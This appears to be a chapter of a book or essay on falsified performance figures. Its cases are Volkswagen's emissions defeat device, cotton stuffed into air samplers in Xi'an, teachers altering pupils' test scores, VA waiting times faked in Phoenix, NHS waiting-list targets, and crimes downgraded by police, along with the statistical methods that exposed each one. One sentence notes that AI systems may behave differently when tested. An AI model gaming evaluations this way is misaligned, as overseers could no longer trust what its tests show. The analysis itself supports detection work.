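Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion in the United States. It had already agreed to spend about $11 billion to compensate customers and finance a fund to reduce NOx pollution. The total is about $26,000 per car. A company that expected to lose that much if caught, and put the chance of being caught at one in ten, would calculate an expected penalty of $2,600 per car. This example is hypothetical, since nobody at Volkswagen in 2006 could have known the final bill. Worldwide, the company has paid more than €33 billion in fines and compensation, according to a Euronews report carried by Newswav, *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal*.

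Individuals have faced later and much smaller penalties. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Euronews (2025) reported that the former head of diesel development received four and a half years in prison, the former head of drivetrain electronics two years and seven months, and the other two suspended sentences. The damage to drivers came to €2.1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The defence has appealed, so the verdicts are not final.

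The fifth and last large fraud trial in Braunschweig over the Volkswagen diesel affair opened on 24 November 2026. The Swiss financial news site cash.ch, in *VW-Dieselaffäre*, reported seven defendants, while the news agency dpa-AFX, in *ROUNDUP* (2026), reported six. According to cash.ch, hearings were scheduled until December 2028. By the end of that year, more than 22 years will have passed since the engineers began work on the software.

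Rupert Stadler, a former head of Audi, received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and was ordered to pay €1.1 million, in a judgment that is now final. A court has provisionally halted the case against Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive at the time, because of his health. He denies any criminal responsibility. cash.ch reports both outcomes in *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*, an article about another Braunschweig trial. Prosecutors in that trial allege that the defendants wanted to increase the company's profits to benefit through their salaries and bonuses.

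If the prosecutors are right, these managers could keep a personal gain while shareholders paid most of the penalty. Stadler's civil settlement also suggests this, since he was to pay Volkswagen €4.1 million although the damage attributed to him was about €300 million. He may still have to pay more, because a court ruled in October 2026 that the shareholders' approval of the settlement was ineffective (MOZ, *Dieselskandal*, 2026).

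### Cotton in the air samplers

Local officials in China also had a reason to want better environmental figures. Since 2005, the central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental goals, according to *Strategic capture* (2025), a study of local pollution monitoring. The study examines a 2016 transfer of data collection from city governments to outside operators.

Xi'an had 13 nationally controlled monitoring stations. The one in Chang'an district automatically sent its readings to Beijing every hour for immediate publication, and local officials were not allowed inside. In February 2016 the station moved to a university roof. InforMEA's *Guiding Case No. 104*, a court case summary on a United Nations environmental law portal, says that Li Sen, the head of the district's monitoring unit, used the move to get a key and memorise the password.

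Li and his subordinates then stuffed cotton into the samplers, the devices that draw in air for analysis. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) counts 28 acts of tampering in February and early March. Li testified that He Limin, the director of the district's environmental bureau, had ordered him "to do whatever it takes" to lower the readings. He Limin argued that he had merely acquiesced. But Li told the court that in 2015, when He Limin was pressing him about high pollution, he had sent the director a photograph of a sampler and explained how to tamper with it.

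A district bureau can do little to clear winter smog within a few days, but anyone with a key can block a sampler in minutes. But the effect was easy to see in a comparison with other stations. On the evening of 5 March, Chang'an's reading for PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, fell from 361 to 213 in three hours, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The next afternoon, presumably because someone had taken the cotton out, Chang'an's reading jumped from 188 to 426 within an hour, while readings at nearby stations barely changed.

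The national monitoring centre noticed the low figures during a routine audit on 5 March. Li's subordinates deleted surveillance footage on 7 and 9 March. In June 2017 a court sentenced Li to 22 months in prison, the director to 19 months and three subordinates to 15 or 16 months each. Two officials from Yanliang, another district of Xi'an, went to prison for 17 and 19 months for doing the same thing. One of them had carried the samplers out of view of the security cameras before putting in the cotton.

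The court convicted the Chang'an officials of disrupting a computer system. The Chinese law article *环境监测中干扰采样行为的刑法定性*, on how criminal law should treat interference with sampling, objects that a system can fail to serve its purpose while still operating normally. Whether or not the objection holds as law, it fits the tampering well. The computers processed and transmitted the readings correctly, but the air reaching the sensor no longer represented the air outside.

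### Why the records looked honest

Volkswagen made the car run clean only during the test, without tampering with the laboratory's sensor. In Xi'an, officials changed what the sensor could detect while the air stayed as dirty as before.

An inspector who checked Volkswagen's test records would have found true readings from a car that followed the required cycle. Repeating the test wouldn't have helped, since both Volkswagens in the road study passed in CARB's own laboratory. In Xi'an, an inspector could have traced a published figure back to the station and found that it matched the sensor's reading. The auditors caught the fraud because they could compare Chang'an with neighbouring stations that measured much the same air. If officials had blocked the samplers at all of these stations equally, the comparison would have revealed much less.

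The two methods also require different safeguards. Better locks, more cameras and an airflow sensor would all make it harder to block a sampler. The officials had to return to the station repeatedly, at some risk each time. Volkswagen's engineers never had to go near the regulators' equipment, so guarding it would not have stopped them.

To catch a car that behaves differently under test, a regulator has to measure it in ordinary use or give it a test that its software can't detect. Such a test is difficult to design because the software can use any consistent difference between the test and normal driving to detect it. Volkswagen's software used the car's speed and later the angle of the steering wheel. If a regulator had started turning the wheel in the laboratory, the engineers could have looked for another difference. It is difficult to design tests for AI systems that treat tests differently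 for the same reason.

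## Altered answers in school examinations

In Chicago's public schools in the 1990s, pupils marked multiple-choice answers in pencil on sheets that a machine later scanned. Before the sheets left the school, teachers or administrators "cleaned" them by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones. This official task gave staff who wanted higher scores an opportunity to change pupils' answers.

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt looked for signs of cheating in the 1993 to 2000 results of the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, which Chicago's pupils took every May. They had each pupil's answer to every question but not the answer sheets, so they couldn't check for erasures.

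### Two signs of a cheating classroom

If a teacher corrects her pupils' answers, their scores jump although they have learned nothing extra. The next year, unless their new teacher also cheats, they make unusually little progress or fall back. In one suspect classroom, pupils gained 1.7 years' worth of progress in a single year, then declined on average in the following one. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom's gain from 0 to 1 against other classrooms in the same grade, subject and year, and calculated

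SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A classroom with the largest gain one year and the smallest the next would score close to 2.

Cheating can also be visible in the answers themselves. The quickest method, filling in the same run of questions correctly for many pupils, leaves a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt used pupils' backgrounds and their past and future scores to predict how likely each answer was, then found the least likely block of identical answers in each classroom. They also measured how closely pupils' answers matched across the whole test, whether the matches were concentrated on a few questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones. They ranked classrooms on each of the four measures and added up the squared ranks.

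Neither unusual score changes nor unusual answers are enough on their own to show cheating. An excellent teacher can produce a large gain, and a class's scores can rise one year and fall the next by chance. Pupils may give similar answers because their teacher spent months on fractions. Even if nobody cheats, some classroom will have the most unusual answers in the city.

In honest classrooms, though, the two signs are only weakly related. Across roughly the least suspicious three quarters of classrooms, those with stranger answers were only slightly more likely to have a large jump followed by a poor year. Among the most suspicious classrooms, such swings became sharply more common. Jacob and Levitt extended the weak relationship to these classrooms and treated the swings above the level it predicted as cheating. This let them estimate how many classrooms cheated without having to decide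 which ones. The estimate assumes that the weak relationship would have continued in honest classrooms with very strange answers, which nobody can observe directly.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of classrooms cheated on any one test, depending on where they set the cutoffs. Between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent cheated on at least one of the four tests that pupils took each year, which they summarize as a minimum of 4 to 5 per cent.

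They call their estimate a minimum because the method misses a lot of moderate cheating. When they altered three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class in their own data, the method detected the change only 4 per cent of the time. When they altered six answers for half the class, it detected fewer than 60 per cent of cases. It wrongly labelled a simulated good teacher who raised scores by as much as the six-answer change only 2 per cent of the time.

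The method can't show whether a teacher changed the answer sheets, gave out answers during the test or taught the questions beforehand, as the Texarkana contractors did. Jacob and Levitt found no significant difference in detected cheating between years when the city reused an old test and years when it introduced a new one, so teaching from old tests was probably not a large part of the cheating they detected.

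### Testing the classrooms again

In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's schools, read Jacob and Levitt's research and invited them to help choose classrooms for retesting. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classrooms. Three to four weeks after the original test, specially trained staff from the central office gave pupils another version and closely guarded the answer sheets. The retest was an independent measure, meaning that it measured the same outcome but teachers didn't produce the results and couldn't alter them.

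The next year's scores didn't exist yet, so the economists had to select classrooms by the current year's gain and the pattern of answers. They also included two groups they didn't suspect, one with large gains and ordinary answers and one chosen at random. The table shows reading results in the test's standard points. A typical pupil gained about 15 points a year.

| Classrooms | Gain on original test | Change on retest | Gain remaining |
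|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| No unusual gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

The staff told pupils that the retest wouldn't affect them, so some may have tried less hard. But lower effort can't explain much of the fall in the suspected classrooms, because scores in the random group dropped by only 2.3 points. Pupils in the second row had made only about half a year's real progress, which suggests their teachers were cheating to hide poor teaching. The teachers in the third row had achieved large gains honestly, and the method didn't mistake them for cheats, which matters as much to an employer as catching the cheats.

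The maths results were similar but less clear-cut. Scores fell by more than 10 points in both suspected groups and by 3.3 points in the group with large gains and ordinary answers. Blocks of identical answers were a poor predictor of how far scores would fall, even though they look like strong evidence of cheating. The best predictor was pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Before 2002 a cheating teacher in Chicago had little reason to fear punishment. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade that had led to disciplinary action, and they estimated that roughly 200 classrooms cheated each year. If both figures are about right, the chance of punishment was around one in 2,000. After the retest, the district investigated 29 classrooms where scores had fallen by more than a year's progress, and it later disciplined a number of teachers, administrators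 and other staff.

### When the scores began to matter

Until 1996 Chicago used the scores mainly to tell teachers and parents how a child was doing. The city then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. If a school didn't improve, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. The city also ended "social promotion", moving pupils up a grade whatever they had learned, and required pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades to reach a minimum score in reading and maths.

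These were threshold targets, which were hardest to reach for classes that were already behind. As the squad model predicts, cheating rose in weak classes but not in strong ones. In a class one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the likelihood of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65. These are large increases compared with the average rate of 1.1 per cent, especially as the city didn't carry out its threat against any elementary school in those years.

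Teachers also cheated more when it was easier. Cheating was 65 per cent less likely in classes that combined several grades, presumably because their pupils took different tests with different correct answers. Teachers who supervised their own pupils' test were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat. Cheating was also more common where more of the pupils' scores counted in the official results. These are correlations, and such classes may differ in other ways, but all are in the direction the model predicts.

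### Atlanta

In Atlanta, investigators used the answer sheets as evidence. In February 2010 a state agency published an analysis of erasures on Georgia's 2009 Criterion-Referenced Competency Test, whose results helped determine whether schools were making the yearly progress that federal law required. The analysis counted "wrong-to-right" erasures, where someone had changed a wrong answer to the right one. Pupils do this honestly too, so the analysis compared each class with the state average.

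The agency flagged classes whose erasures were more than three standard deviations from the average. If erasures followed a bell curve, only about one class in 740 would be that far above the average by chance. Yet in 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, more than a fifth of classes were flagged. The same was true of only 54 of the roughly 1,800 such schools in the rest of Georgia.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011), which had first questioned the scores, reported that Atlanta's school district investigated suspicious erasures at 58 schools, but the governor rejected its findings. He appointed three special investigators, whose team conducted more than 2,100 interviews. They concluded in *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* (Governor's Special Investigators, 2011) that staff had cheated in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They implicated 178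 educators, including 38 head teachers, and 82 of the 178 confessed. These schools were already under suspicion, so the proportion doesn't apply to the whole district. But the confessions made the case much stronger than statistics alone could, and the investigators wrote that the erasure analysis was "no longer a mere red flag" (quoted in Baeder, 2011, *State Report Finds Egregious Cheating in Atlanta*).

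*Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011) reports that the investigators blamed several causes, but mainly the pressure to meet targets. It also reports that officials had ignored clear warnings since the winter of 2005–06, and that erasures fell in 2010, when the state was already examining the previous year's tests.

Staff had good reason to keep quiet. The first person to report cheating to the investigators had told his superiors months earlier, and they had quickly cleared the people he accused and reprimanded him. One head teacher told staff to say they knew nothing: "just stick to the story and it will go away." According to the investigators, the district's chief of human resources ordered early drafts of a lawyer's critical report on one school to be destroyed. In Friebel and Guriev's model, managers pay employees for their silence, but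 in Atlanta employees seem to have kept quiet out of fear, without being paid.

The investigators concluded that the superintendent, Beverly Hall, and her senior staff either knew about the cheating or should have known. They had accepted praise for the rising scores, so exposing the cheating would have damaged their own record. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2016) reports that some school administrators eventually went to prison over the scandal.

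### Too many scores of 65

That paper is mainly about New York, where teachers could also change results through the judgements they made when marking. High school pupils there take the Regents Examinations, which include essays and other open questions as well as multiple choice. Until the reforms of 2011 to 2013, teachers at the pupils' own schools marked the exams.

Scores run from 0 to 100. In the period studied, pupils needed at least 65 in five core subjects for a Regents diploma, while 55 was at first enough for a more basic one. State rules required schools to re-mark maths and science papers that scored between 60 and 64. The rule was meant to ensure accuracy, but it gave teachers a second look at the papers that had narrowly failed.

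In the final version of *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Dee, Dobbie and colleagues measured cheating by looking for bunching of scores near the cutoffs. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of scores, leaving out those near the cutoffs, to estimate what honest marking would have produced. They then compared the curve with the actual scores. If the curve predicts 500 exam papers between 60 and 64 but only 300 appear there, and there are 200 more than expected at 65, then markers probably moved about 200 papers over the cutoff. Each side of the cutoff gives an imperfect estimate of the same number, so they averaged the two.

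The method doesn't identify which particular papers were falsified. It worked well in New York because only the markers had the chart that converted marks into final scores, so pupils couldn't aim for exactly 65. Correcting honest mistakes wouldn't produce the same pattern, because careful re-marking should lower some scores as well as raise others. Tests for younger pupils that the state marked centrally showed no jump at the cutoff.

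Dee and colleagues studied 1.6 million core exams in New York City from 2004 to 2010. They estimated that teachers had inflated 43.9 per cent of scores in the narrow range around the cutoffs, or nearly 6 per cent of all scores. The 2016 version of the paper gave roughly the same figures. They found inflation throughout the school system, from about 24 per cent of scores near a cutoff at the tenth percentile of schools to about 56 per cent at the ninetieth.

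Newspapers exposed the pattern in February 2011, and in May the state ordered schools to stop re-marking papers that had just missed the cutoff. In 2012 some schools joined a pilot scheme in which teachers from other schools marked their papers at central sites. By June 2013 every school in the city used central marking. The table gives the estimated share of inflated scores around the 65 cutoff.

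| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, re-marking banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, pilot schools marked centrally | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, all schools marked centrally | None detected | None detected |

The ban on re-marking removed most of the inflation, although teachers could still be generous when they first marked a paper. Central marking removed the rest. The 2012 comparison is especially useful because both groups had the same exams and the same ban, and only the pilot schools lost control of the marking. It doesn't show whether central marking would have been enough without the earlier ban.

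### What inflated scores did to pupils

The reforms also let Dee and colleagues study how false passes affected pupils. Because they couldn't tell which pupils' scores teachers had raised, they compared pupils who scored around 65 before the reforms with those who did so afterwards. They used pupils with higher scores to allow for other changes over the same years.

They estimated that an inflated pass increased a pupil's chance of graduating from high school by 16.7 percentage points. They also estimated that it reduced the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, but this estimate is much less certain, and its margin of error just includes zero.

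The two effects probably concern different pupils. After the reforms, about half of those who lost an inflated pass retook the exam, passed and graduated with an ordinary Regents diploma. Nearly a quarter would have failed to graduate anyway. About 17 per cent did not get a diploma that the inflated score would have given them. Another 10 per cent or so passed later and went on to advanced courses, apparently because studying the basics again had prepared them better.

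Score inflation produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year across the city. Dee and colleagues couldn't measure whether it also made employers trust the diploma less, which would have hurt pupils who had passed honestly.

### Kindness as a motive

Some of the teachers who inflated scores may have wanted to help their pupils rather than themselves. Dee and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation in New York. Inflation was already common in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city governments began to judge schools by their results, and it was more common then than from 2008 to 2010. Schools in trouble under those systems inflated scores about as often as successful ones. A randomised experiment offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets based partly on Regents results. Teachers in those schools inflated 41.3 per cent of scores near the cutoffs, compared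 with 44.2 per cent in schools without the bonus.

This is good evidence that bonuses and official ratings weren't the main cause. The evidence that teachers acted out of kindness is weaker, because Dee and colleagues infer it by ruling out other explanations. Teachers might also have wanted to avoid complaints from parents or another year with the same pupils. Or they may have followed their department's custom, since inflation in a subject persisted more strongly where the same teachers stayed.

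A 62 reported as a 65 is a false record, even if the teacher meant to be kind. Among pupils near a cutoff, teachers were also less likely to raise the scores of black and Hispanic pupils and of those with poor behaviour records.

A kind motive changes which remedies will work. In the squad model, falsification stops when the expected penalty exceeds the pay for a false point. A teacher who cares about a pupil's diploma gains something from a false pass even if the school pays her nothing. She may also have a low lying cost, meaning little inner reluctance to falsify, apart from any risk of being caught. Removing bonuses wouldn't have changed either of these, but giving the papers to strangers removed her opportunity to help.

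Chicago's teachers may have cheated both to help their pupils and to protect their schools. The end of social promotion threatened pupils with repeating a year but had no direct effect on teachers' pay, and cheating in weak classes still rose. It is unclear how much of the increase this policy explains, because Jacob and Levitt write that it had a larger effect than school probation, while the coefficients in their table imply the opposite. But teachers' choice of which pupils to help looks more like an effort to protect the school. Jacob and Levitt found that teachers cheated most for pupils somewhat below the national norm, whom a few extra points could lift over the line that counted for probation, and were less likely to alter the answers of pupils whose scores didn't count officially.

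Kindness is a less convincing explanation in Atlanta, where staff worked under threat. According to the Office of Governor Nathan Deal, thousands of children there missed out on remedial teaching because their false results suggested they didn't need it.

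## Hospital waiting times: targets met and targets faked

False waiting times, like Atlanta's false test scores, can conceal people who need help. In the 2000s and early 2010s, two public health systems put their hospitals under heavy pressure to shorten waits. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, staff across the country falsified the figures. In England's National Health Service (NHS), hospitals did treat long-waiting patients sooner, but they also removed more people from the waiting list that counted towards the targets.

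### How Phoenix recorded a wait of no days

The VA's target was to see patients within 14 days. In February 2014 a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments in Phoenix, Arizona. The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published its findings in *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014).

For existing patients, the recorded wait began on the "desired date", when the patient wanted to be seen. Schedulers were supposed to ask for that date before looking for a free slot. Many found a slot first, asked the patient whether it would do, left the scheduling program, then went back in and entered the slot's date as the desired date. A veteran who wanted to come the next day but accepted an appointment in ten weeks would have a recorded wait of zero days. Of the 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors whom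 investigators asked, 30 worked from the available dates in this way. In the 2013 financial year, 66 per cent of existing patients' primary care appointments had a recorded wait of zero days.

Staff could also alter an appointment's record after booking it. Supervisors told schedulers to review a report of appointments with waits over 14 days. Of the 34 staff who knew about the report, 11 said they had "fixed" entries or been told to. Seven described booking a new appointment on top of the old one, for the same date and time but with a later desired date. The software then dropped the old entry without recording a cancellation.

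The recorded wait for new patients began only when a scheduler created an appointment or put the patient on the official electronic waiting list, so any delay in doing this shortened it. From early 2013 new patients had to ring a helpline, whose staff printed each request for someone else to enter. Only about three people regularly entered them. Some staff kept printouts in their desks for weeks and destroyed them after entering the names. In April 2014 about 1,400 veterans were on the official list, while more than 3,500 others were waiting without being on it, many of them on what VA OIG called unofficial wait lists.

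Entering a false desired date falsifies the raw record. Late entry is closer to what Skolnick's police did when they held back a complaint, because the first few weeks of the wait are missing even though every date in the record may be true.

To estimate the real waits, investigators randomly sampled completed appointments and looked for the earliest sign that each patient had wanted care. The average waits below come from 226 appointments in VA OIG's interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014).

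| Primary care in Phoenix | Reported | Investigators' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait of new patients, 2013 | 24 days | 115 days |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% |
| All patients seen within 7 days of desired date, June to August 2013 | 86% | 59% |

The estimates leave out everyone who was still waiting, but at least a quarter of the 226 patients had received some care in the meantime, for example in the emergency department.

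The hospital's director, Sharon Helman, claimed the 50 and 86 per cent figures in her self-assessment for 2013. She received an $8,495 award and a 1.5 per cent pay rise, and the VA later withdrew both. When a doctor at another VA hospital system asked how Phoenix had cut its waits for new patients, the chief of primary care, Christopher Burke, wrote to a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?" Primary care doctors' pay depended partly on another measure, the number of days until a doctor's third free appointment. This measure improves when appointments go unfilled, even if patients are waiting. By August 2013 it had fallen from 231 days to about 12, while about 1,200 veterans were on the waiting list without an appointment.

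Some of the error may have been honest. Burke had asked whether clerks had orders not to book anyone more than 14 days ahead, and was told they did not. His best guess was that the clerks were slow and filled only the nearest slots, leaving later ones empty, so a large share of the patients they did book were seen quickly. He thought the share seen within 14 days then fell from 50 to 35 per cent because the clerks had become more efficient.

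The VA OIG examined the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. It could not conclude that delay had caused any of the deaths. It also found 40 patients who had died while on the official list, but this is weaker evidence than the whistleblower's allegation suggests, because some patients on any long list will die of causes that an earlier appointment would not have prevented.

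### A target without the doctors to meet it

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs the VA's hospitals, audited itself in May and June 2014. According to VA OIG's summary, it found that the 14-day target was "simply not attainable" because there were too few appointments for a growing number of patients. The agency called it a failure of leadership to impose the target before working out what resources meeting it would take.

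Phoenix had made some real improvements. It moved distant appointments to earlier dates by spreading new patients among its doctors, and Burke wrote that primary care had tripled the number of daily slots for them. But he expected the figures to look worse if clerks filled every slot. In urology, two specialists left in 2013 and the hospital replaced only one. In January 2014 the hospital stopped its doctors from making new outpatient referrals to urology and closed 344 pending ones without first deciding how the patients would get care. Investigators reviewed 115 of these patients and found that 47 had eventually seen a urologist outside the VA, after waiting 167 days on average.

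This is extreme target tension, which the squad model predicts will lead to falsification. The squad in the model could at least solve more burglaries, but a scheduler in Phoenix couldn't hire a doctor or lengthen the working day. Almost the only thing the scheduler could improve was the entry on the screen.

The problem was already known. VA OIG had issued 18 reports on scheduling and waits since 2005, and in an April 2010 memorandum a senior official had described many of the same tricks and told hospitals to stop using them. From 2010 hospital directors had to certify every year that they followed the scheduling rules. In 2013 they resisted, partly because they feared signing off on figures that might be wrong, and headquarters waived the requirement. Some audit controls in the scheduling software were also switched off, so investigators couldn't always tell who had changed a record. The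 practice was likely to be discovered, but the expected penalty was low because discovery had led to so little punishment.

In the national audit, 13 per cent of the scheduling staff interviewed said they had been instructed to enter a desired date other than the one the patient gave, and auditors found at least one such case in 76 per cent of facilities. After the interim report on Phoenix, the acting secretary removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts. About a year after the final report, the inspector general received new allegations from Phoenix that staff were wrongly discontinuing requests for care. These allegations led to VA OIG's *Review of Alleged Consult Management Issues*.

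### "Targets and terror" in England

In 2000 the English government set a maximum wait for planned hospital treatment, counted from a specialist's decision to admit the patient. The limit fell in steps from 18 months in March 2001 to six months at the end of 2005. By 2008 it was 18 weeks, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. Officials checked progress every month and published the results. Managers of failing hospitals could lose their jobs, while successful hospitals gained more autonomy. The government also gave each NHS trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals, an annual rating of zero to three stars. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes this system as naming and shaming.

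Bevan and Hood (2006) were wary of government by targets. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, they compare it to Soviet planning, which also succeeded at first. They argue that government by targets assumes that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole, and also assumes that gaming and measurement errors don't matter. Their evidence of gaming includes misreported ambulance response times.

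A comparison with Scotland can test whether the targets also did any good. Scotland shared England's health policy until 1999, when it gained control of its own. It kept a 12-month guarantee but published no figures for individual hospitals and put little pressure on managers. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared how waits changed in the two countries between 1997–99 and 2000–04. If waits would otherwise have changed in parallel, the gap that opened between the countries is the effect of the English policy. The table shows the paper's estimates in days, after allowing for a common yearly trend. Nine in ten patients waited less than the 90th percentile.

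| Point in the distribution | Change in Scotland | Change in England | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | −0.6 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Median | −2.2 | −1.2 | +1.0 (not significant) |
| 75th percentile | +0.4 | −11.0 | −11.4 |
| 90th percentile | +48.2 | −7.3 | −55.4 |
| Mean | +12.0 | −0.7 | −12.7 |

The 55-day gain for the longest waits is therefore mostly an increase in waits that England avoided. That still counts as an effect of the targets if English waits would have grown as Scottish ones did without them. Waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed similar trends to Scotland's, which supports that assumption. How much of the difference comes from each country is less certain than the difference itself, because it depends on the yearly trend. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) similarly compares England with Wales, and Propper and colleagues cite an earlier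 version as also finding that targets cut waits.

English hospitals probably did not fake the improvement in waiting times, although they supplied the figures themselves. Planned admissions rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland, and it is much harder to invent an admission than to change a date. Additions to the waiting list rose by about 8 per cent, so hospitals do not seem to have shortened their queues by refusing to add people. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, and by 2.1 points among emergency heart-attack patients. These figures suggest that hospitals were not neglecting emergencies, though the targets may not explain the fall among heart-attack patients, who don't join a waiting list.

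*Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) reports different results from published and unpublished figures, but with either set, the share of people with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland.

### Patients who left the list

The English target covered only an "active list" of patients ready for treatment. A hospital could suspend a patient who was medically unfit or couldn't come on the date offered, and the time spent suspended didn't count. It could also remove a patient from the list, for instance because he had died or been treated elsewhere. Both practices were legitimate but open to abuse.

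Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of its waiting patients whose wait would exceed the target unless they were treated within the next three months, and tracked hospitals as this share changed. An increase of one percentage point led an average hospital to admit about 40 more patients in a quarter. It also led the hospital to take about 22 others off the active list, 14 through removal and 8 through temporary suspension.

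Suspending a patient from the list was falsification if the patient was fit and willing to have surgery, but it made the list more accurate if the patient was too ill. The totals don't distinguish between these cases. Propper and colleagues lean towards the view that the suspensions were legitimate, because they found no sign that patients' health suffered. But their health measures cover only patients whom hospitals treated. They acknowledge that a patient removed from the list may have had no hospital treatment at all, in which case their data would not show any effect on that patient's health.

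In 2025 and 2026 removals were again in dispute in England, this time over "unreported removals", meaning patients who leave the waiting list without a reported treatment. Suppose that 100 people join a list in a month and hospitals report treating 80. The list should grow by 20. If it grows by only 5, another 15 people have left without a reported treatment. Some may have died, been treated privately or been on the list twice by mistake, while others may still need an operation. Someone independent would have to trace a sample of them to find out why they left, as the investigators in Phoenix did when they went back to the medical records.

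### Why the results differed

Capacity is the most convincing explanation. When the English targets began, very few patients were waiting longer than 18 months, so most hospitals could meet the first target with little effort. The later steps were announced years ahead, which gave hospitals time to reorganise, and the government increased spending over the same period. Propper and colleagues found that the gains remained after they allowed for spending, but they thought reorganising is probably easier when money is plentiful. In Phoenix, by contrast, new patients were waiting 115 days on average against a target of 14.

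The pressure on English hospitals grew as the waiting-time limit fell. By the end of the period, more than a fifth of the waiting patients at an average hospital were at risk of waiting longer than the next target allowed, and in the most stretched tenth of hospitals the share was two in five. Since pressure increased both treatment and removals, English hospitals seem to have behaved like the squad in the model, which meets a harder target with a mixture of real and false points.

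Hospital staff kept the record in both systems, so the two may not have differed in that respect. They did differ in which event started the waiting-time clock. In England it was a specialist's decision about a patient, whereas in Phoenix it was a clerk's own entry, which the clerk could postpone or retype. The English clock had a gap too, because it excluded the wait between a family doctor's referral and the first visit to the specialist.

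External checks explain less than one might expect. The VA had an active inspector general, but its warnings went unheeded for nine years. England's monthly monitoring showed whether a hospital's figures met the target, not whether they were true. The English studies also could have missed the kind of falsification VA OIG found, because unlike VA OIG they didn't check individual waits against medical records.

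The comparison with Scotland gives good reason to believe that strong targets can produce real improvement. The comparison between England and the VA is much weaker evidence about why such targets sometimes fail, because the two differ in funding, patients, the length of the wait they tried to control, and much else. Comparing VA hospitals that had doctors to spare with those that had none would better test whether capacity made the difference.

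## Crimes recorded as lesser offences

A scheduler in Phoenix who entered a false date knew that it was false, but the right way to classify a crime is often less clear to a police officer. Suppose a hotel guest throws a telephone at a clerk and scratches him. Smith and Purtell (2006), in *Managing Crime Counts*, explain that New York's police must record this as a felony assault because the guest used an object and caused an injury. Some officers and prosecutors thought a felony should involve a weapon more like a knife and an injury that needs hospital treatment. An officer who recorded the incident as a minor assault might be making an honest mistake or trying to keep the figure for serious crime down, and the entry would look the same either way.

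At this step of the measuring chain, the crime is real and the officer may even describe it accurately, but someone with discretion decides which offence to record it as.

### From a victim's report to a published figure

A crime has to pass through several decisions before it appears in the statistics, and it can drop out at any of them.

| Step | What someone decides | How a serious crime can drop out |
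|---|---|---|
| A victim contacts the police | Whether to take a report | An officer refuses, or insists that the victim come to the station |
| An officer writes an account | Which facts and values to include | The officer calls a theft "lost property" or lowers the value of the goods |
| The incident gets a number | Whether several calls concern one event | Several burglaries share a number |
| Someone chooses the offence | Which legal category fits | A robbery becomes a theft and an assault |
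| Supervisors review the report | Whether to approve, return or change it | A supervisor lowers the offence or holds the report back |
| The department publishes its figures | Which offences to include | The lesser offence isn't on the list |

Many American police figures include only the most serious offence in each incident, so the theft and assault involved in a robbery normally aren't counted separately. If an officer splits the robbery into those two offences, the department records one more entry but one fewer robbery. A retired New York officer described a clear robbery that was split into two misdemeanours. His superiors reasoned that it made no difference because the victim couldn't identify the robber.

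Merging incidents also lowers the count, and can happen innocently. *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), from the D.C. Office of the Inspector General, gives an example. In August 2025 a police supervisor in Washington, D.C. told a dispatcher to log three calls under one number, believing they concerned the same event. The calls were about three separate burglaries close together. The police recorded them correctly only because the dispatcher had asked about it.

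Delaying a report moves the crime into a later month's figures, because Washington counts crimes by the date of the report. Delay can also hide unsolved crimes. In Campbell's clearance-rate example, police held complaints back until they had solved the crime.

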